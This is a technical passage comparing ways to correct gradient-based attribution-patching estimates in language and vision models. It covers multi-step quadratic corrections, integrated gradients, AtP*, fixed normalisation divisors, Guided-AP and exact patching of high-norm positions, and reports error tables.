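Each step has length ‖δ‖/K, so the cubic bound limits its remainder to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). The K remainders together cannot exceed

L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

Doubling the number of steps therefore reduces the bound to a quarter. For the logistic function, a patch of 10 from a = 1 has a true effect of 0.269, but the single quadratic step gives −2.58. Five steps give 0.220 and ten give 0.255, so this doubling reduces the error by a factor of 3.6.

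Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, also follows the path from a to a′ but uses only gradients. It averages the slope at several points along the path and multiplies that average by the path's length. The table shows Zhang and Wang's results for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They did not run integrated gradients on the largest models because of the compute it would take.

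| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One quadratic step | Five quadratic steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
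| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

Five steps fixed the failure in Pythia-410M and removed most of the error on the name task in Llama-3.1-8B. They made little difference on factual completion in any model.

It is unclear why. If each path moves only one head, both methods should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3 percent with 10 points and 18.5 percent with 35. On factual completion in the three smaller models, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other, but both had errors of 32 to 64 percent.

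This suggests that both methods had nearly converged, but on something other than the effect the exact patches measured. The same pattern could also occur if both methods missed a very abrupt jump. The 48.7 percent error in Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be weak evidence of how large patches affect the correction.

### Moving one position or all of them

Integrated gradients can follow a path that moves a single site from its old activation to its new one and lets all others change in response, or a path that moves every site together.

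The joint path takes far less compute, because each point on it needs one forward and one backward pass however many sites there are. But it measures each site's contribution when all the sites move together, rather than the effect of moving that site alone. In the earlier example, M = xy, moving x alone from 0 to 1 has no effect. If x and y move from 0 to 1 together, the slope for x rises from 0 to 1 along the path, and integrated gradients assigns an effect of ½ to each site.

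These two halves add up to the exact effect of changing both. The joint path is therefore useful for dividing the total difference between two images among their positions. It does not estimate the effect of changing only one position, even with more points.

The single-site path estimates the patch's effect, but its last point is the exact patch. A researcher who only wants the size of the effect can run that one forward pass and skip the rest. The same applies to the multi-step correction, because every step after the first needs its own forward pass with a partly patched activation.

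Zhang and Wang estimate that single-site integrated gradients with ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task in Llama-3.1-8B, or 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching all 1,024 heads exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, exact patching would take a thirtieth of the compute, or about 20 GPU-hours per task. The single quadratic step took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models, so it may have saved little or nothing over exact patching.

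Measured times support this more directly. Zhang and colleagues took about 169 seconds to apply the five-step correction to 256 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but only 53 to 125 seconds to patch the whole layer exactly.

### Correcting only the flagged estimates

Selective correction adds the quadratic term only where the reliability score exceeds a threshold τ. Zhang and Wang prove a bound for the sum of the separate effects. The error of that sum is at most

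τ Σ |Δ̂ᵢ| + (1/6) Σ L₃,ᵢ‖δᵢ‖³,

where the first sum covers the components below the threshold and the second covers all of them. The second sum grows with the cube of each patch size, so a few very long patches can make the bound useless. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the total, so a small total error does not mean that each estimate is accurate.

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, selective correction with a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97 percent of the full correction's improvement with a reported 28 percent of its compute. In three other models, with a threshold of 0.3, it reduced the median error by only 10 to 30 percent.

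Correcting only the flagged components probably doesn't save compute, because the score used to flag them already contains δᵀHδ. Once a researcher has computed a component's score, correcting its estimate takes only an addition. Selection can save compute only if the score comes from a faster approximation, or if the flagged components receive something slower than the correction, such as an exact patch.

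### Equal steps after a jump in norm

Equal steps work poorly when one vector is much longer than the other. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation moves from (0, 1) to (100, 0), and the first coordinate of the normalised output rises from 0 to 1, with nearly all of the rise in the first few percent of the path. The table compares several estimates of this rise and includes the same calculation for a new vector ten times as long as the old one.

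| Method | New vector 10 times as long | New vector 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate | 10 | 100 |
| One quadratic step | 20 | 200 |
| Five equal quadratic steps | 2.3 | 24 |
| Ten gradients, at the start of each equal step | 1.5 | 10 |
| Ten gradients, at the middle of each equal step | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Five gradients, spaced by angle | 1.004 | 1.004 |

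When the new vector is 100 times as long, the slope at the start is 100. The five-step correction applies this slope to the first fifth of the path, which gives 20, and the curvature adds another 4. By then the output has nearly finished turning, so the remaining four steps add almost nothing and the first step's error remains.

Midpoints underestimate the change instead. The first midpoint is 5 percent of the way along the path, where the output's first coordinate has already reached 0.98, so the sum misses most of the rise. Using a hundred midpoints would give 0.99, but a hundred quadratic steps would still give about 1.17.

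The tenfold case is closer to the outliers that Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, and ten midpoints are enough for it. Five quadratic steps still give an estimate more than twice the true change. The number of equal steps a patch needs therefore depends on the ratio of the two norms and whether the method evaluates the slope exactly at the short vector.

Spacing the points evenly by angle solves the problem in this example. The vector turns by 90 degrees in total, so one can divide the turn into five equal parts and compute the slope at the middle of each, at 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81 degrees. For the hundredfold case, these points are at about 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.9 and 5.9 percent of the path. Each slope is multiplied by the rate at which t changes with the angle there and by the size of one part in radians, and the estimate is the sum of these products. It equals 1.004 regardless of the ratio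 of the norms.

A researcher can calculate these points before running the model, because both vectors are already saved. The points cluster near the short vector, which is at the start of the path when the patch replaces a short vector with a long one, and at the end when it does the reverse. On a joint path between two images, some positions go from short to long and others from long to short, so the points should cluster at both ends.

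This spacing accounts only for the first normalisation. If a later layer's output stays flat and then jumps halfway along the path, points near one end will miss the jump. A researcher could add points wherever neighbouring slopes differ greatly, but for a single position this would again take more compute than the exact patch.

### Repairing attention and cancellation

Other corrections address specific weaknesses of the gradient. AtP*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the steps after it.

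For a query, the method combines the new query with the old keys to get the new attention weights. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of M with respect to that weight. For a key, it can use a shortcut. If only one score in a row changes, that position's new weight is

α′ = σ(log(α/(1 − α)) + Δs),

where α is the old weight, Δs is the change in the score and σ is the logistic function. The other weights in the row keep their proportions to each other. With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

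In the earlier example of a saturated sink, this formula gives the correct drop in weight, 0.79, instead of the gradient's 0.06.

In a comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that their own implementation of AtP* reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 percent. The quadratic correction reduced it to 1.0 percent but took about three times as much compute.

The attention fix is poorly suited to a patch of the whole residual-stream vector. Such a patch changes the query, key and value together, so the estimate must also include the product of the change in attention weight and the change in value. The patched vector also continues along the residual stream, where every later layer normalises it again. Recomputing one softmax exactly does not correct the errors at those later steps.

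AtP* also includes gradient dropout, which addresses cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effects through later layers. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers.

In the earlier example of cancellation, the gradient gave a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.99, for a total of 0.01 instead of the true 0.1. Suppose that the component is a neuron in a 32-layer model and that its indirect effect passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. The combined score is

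(1 + 30 × 0.01)/31 ≈ 0.042.

This score is still too small, but it is four times the plain estimate, so the neuron moves up the ranking. The score no longer has a sign, and its size is not meant to match the true effect.

Gradient dropout cannot detect an activation plateau because it takes all its gradients at the same expansion point. If M is flat there along every route through the network, all these estimates are close to zero. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so gradient dropout also helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

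### Holding the normalisation fixed

Nanda suggested treating the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues worked out what this does to a single normalisation step. If the old vector has length 1, the estimated output is simply the new vector, and its distance from the true output is

|‖a′‖/‖a‖ − 1|.

This formula does not include the angle between the vectors, so the fixed divisor is exact if they have the same length, even when they point in very different directions. The ordinary gradient has an error of 1 if the vectors are equally long and at right angles.

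The fixed divisor's advantage mostly disappears when the norms differ. If an outlier with a norm of 500 replaces an ordinary vector with a norm of 50 at right angles to it, the error is 9 with the fixed divisor and 9.06 without it. If the ordinary vector replaces the outlier, the errors are 0.9 and 1.35, respectively.

The fixed divisor makes the estimate worse if the vectors differ mainly in length. For the two parallel high-norm vectors in Llama 2 7B, the fixed-divisor estimate has an error of 2.3 when the shorter vector is replaced, while the ordinary gradient has no error. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a start token's vector varies slightly in length between prompts.

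Kramár and colleagues expect the fixed divisor to help with residual-stream patches in general but did not test it on a model. Their formula suggests using it at ordinary positions where the vectors have similar norms and large angles between them, and avoiding it where long vectors point in almost the same direction.

### Learning a correction from exact patches

Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, patches some components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows.

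1. Compute the gradient estimates for all neurons.
2. Patch a representative sample of 64 neurons exactly, and take the median of their errors.
3. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
4. Use the exact effects for these 256 neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

The method relies on many errors having the same sign. Its advantage over patching only the largest estimates is the benefit of the best possible shared shift, minus both the loss from estimating that shift from a sample and the loss from having fewer exact patches for the largest estimates.

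On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time to patch the largest estimates. The sampled median achieved 96 to 97 percent of the benefit of the best shared shift. In two larger Qwen3 models, Guided-AP reduced the error by 11 to 24 percent.

These neurons were an easy case for attribution patching. In a subset of the Gemma prompts, the uncorrected estimates had a total absolute error of only 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the total absolute effect. The results therefore do not show that a shared shift can correct large errors.

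Zhang and colleagues also tested whether corrections transfer between prompts. They patched attention heads on 50 prompts and used the average error of each measured head to correct its estimated average effect over 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the transferred correction raised the error by 52 percent. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may have been unusual. On a subject-verb agreement task, they found no clear benefit.

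Using earlier prompts to decide which heads to patch also had mixed results. With 16 exact patches per prompt, the learned choice reduced the error by 12 percent on the name task in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29 percent on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons assume that the compute for calibration is spread over 10,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, 108 of the 120 comparisons clearly favoured more exact patches, and none clearly favoured learning.

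ProbeCal uses the random-sign estimates of curvature described earlier instead of exact measurements on the calibration prompts. It reduced the error of average effects on factual completion by 46 percent, less than Guided-AP did. With 128 exact patches per prompt on that task, using ProbeCal to choose which heads to patch gave errors 31 to 35 percent lower than patching the heads with the largest estimates. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B with 16 patches, ProbeCal's choice of heads raised the error by 39 percent.

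ProbeCal measures curvature only at the expansion point, so its correction of average effects has the same weakness as a single quadratic step.

### Shared corrections and extreme positions

A shared shift can greatly reduce the average error in an image without improving the high-norm positions. If 2,196 ordinary positions each have an error of 0.01 and 108 high-norm positions each have an error of 1, the median error in a random sample of 64 positions would almost certainly be 0.01.

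Adding this median to every estimate removes the error at the ordinary positions but only 1 percent of the error at the high-norm positions. The total error falls by 18 percent, from 130 to 107, similar to the gains in Gemma-2-9B. Patching the 108 high-norm positions exactly would reduce the total error by 83 percent.

A separate shift for high-norm positions would not work well either. In the toy normalisation example with a tenfold difference in norms, the error is −9 when the long vector replaces the short one and 0.9 when the short one replaces the long one. Two unrelated images would produce both kinds of replacement, and the errors would also depend on the angle between the vectors and the response of later layers.

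One could sample each kind separately, but each group has only about 54 positions. Measuring 16 from each would save only 76 forward passes, or 38 seconds at half a second per pass.

A correction learned for a high-norm patch in one image may not transfer to the next, where the high-norm patch may be at another position. An attention head, by contrast, is the same component in every prompt. Start tokens and registers keep their positions, so corrections learned for them are more likely to transfer, although nobody appears to have tested this.

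### Patching the high-norm positions exactly

For high-norm positions, exact patching may take less compute than any correction that handles one position at a time. In the earlier hypothetical model with 2,304 visual tokens and 32 layers, about 108 positions are high-norm in at least one of two unrelated images, and patching them takes 54 seconds per layer.

The early layers need no such patches. Suppose that the long vectors appear at layer 12 of 32, about as far through the network as in DINOv2 ViT-g, and stay at the same positions until the last layer. The full count for one pair of images is then

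108 positions × 21 layers = 2,268 exact patches.

This takes about 19 minutes, compared with more than ten hours for all combinations of layer and position. A patch also leaves the layers before it unchanged, so the software can start from saved activations. On average, only about 10 of the 32 layers then need to run, which would reduce the time to about six minutes.

A quadratic correction at the same positions would take much longer. If each isolated Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as seven forward passes, 2,268 of them would take more than two hours and still leave the remainder uncorrected.

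Models with registers need even fewer exact patches. Four registers in all 32 layers require 128 patches, which take about a minute. In a language model, the start token needs at most one patch per layer.

The count grows with the number of images. It would also grow with a lower cutoff for high-norm positions or a model that has more of them. A hundred pairs would take about 32 hours, or ten with saved activations.

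If too many positions need exact patches, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching them in blocks. For example, a researcher could divide the 2,304 positions of one layer into 48 blocks of 48, patch each block, and then patch each position in the five blocks with the largest effects, for a total of 288 forward passes. This method can miss important positions whose effects cancel within a block, so it is safer to patch the high-norm positions separately first.

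One more forward pass per layer can replace all 108 high-norm vectors at once. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the 108 separate effects, the positions interact.
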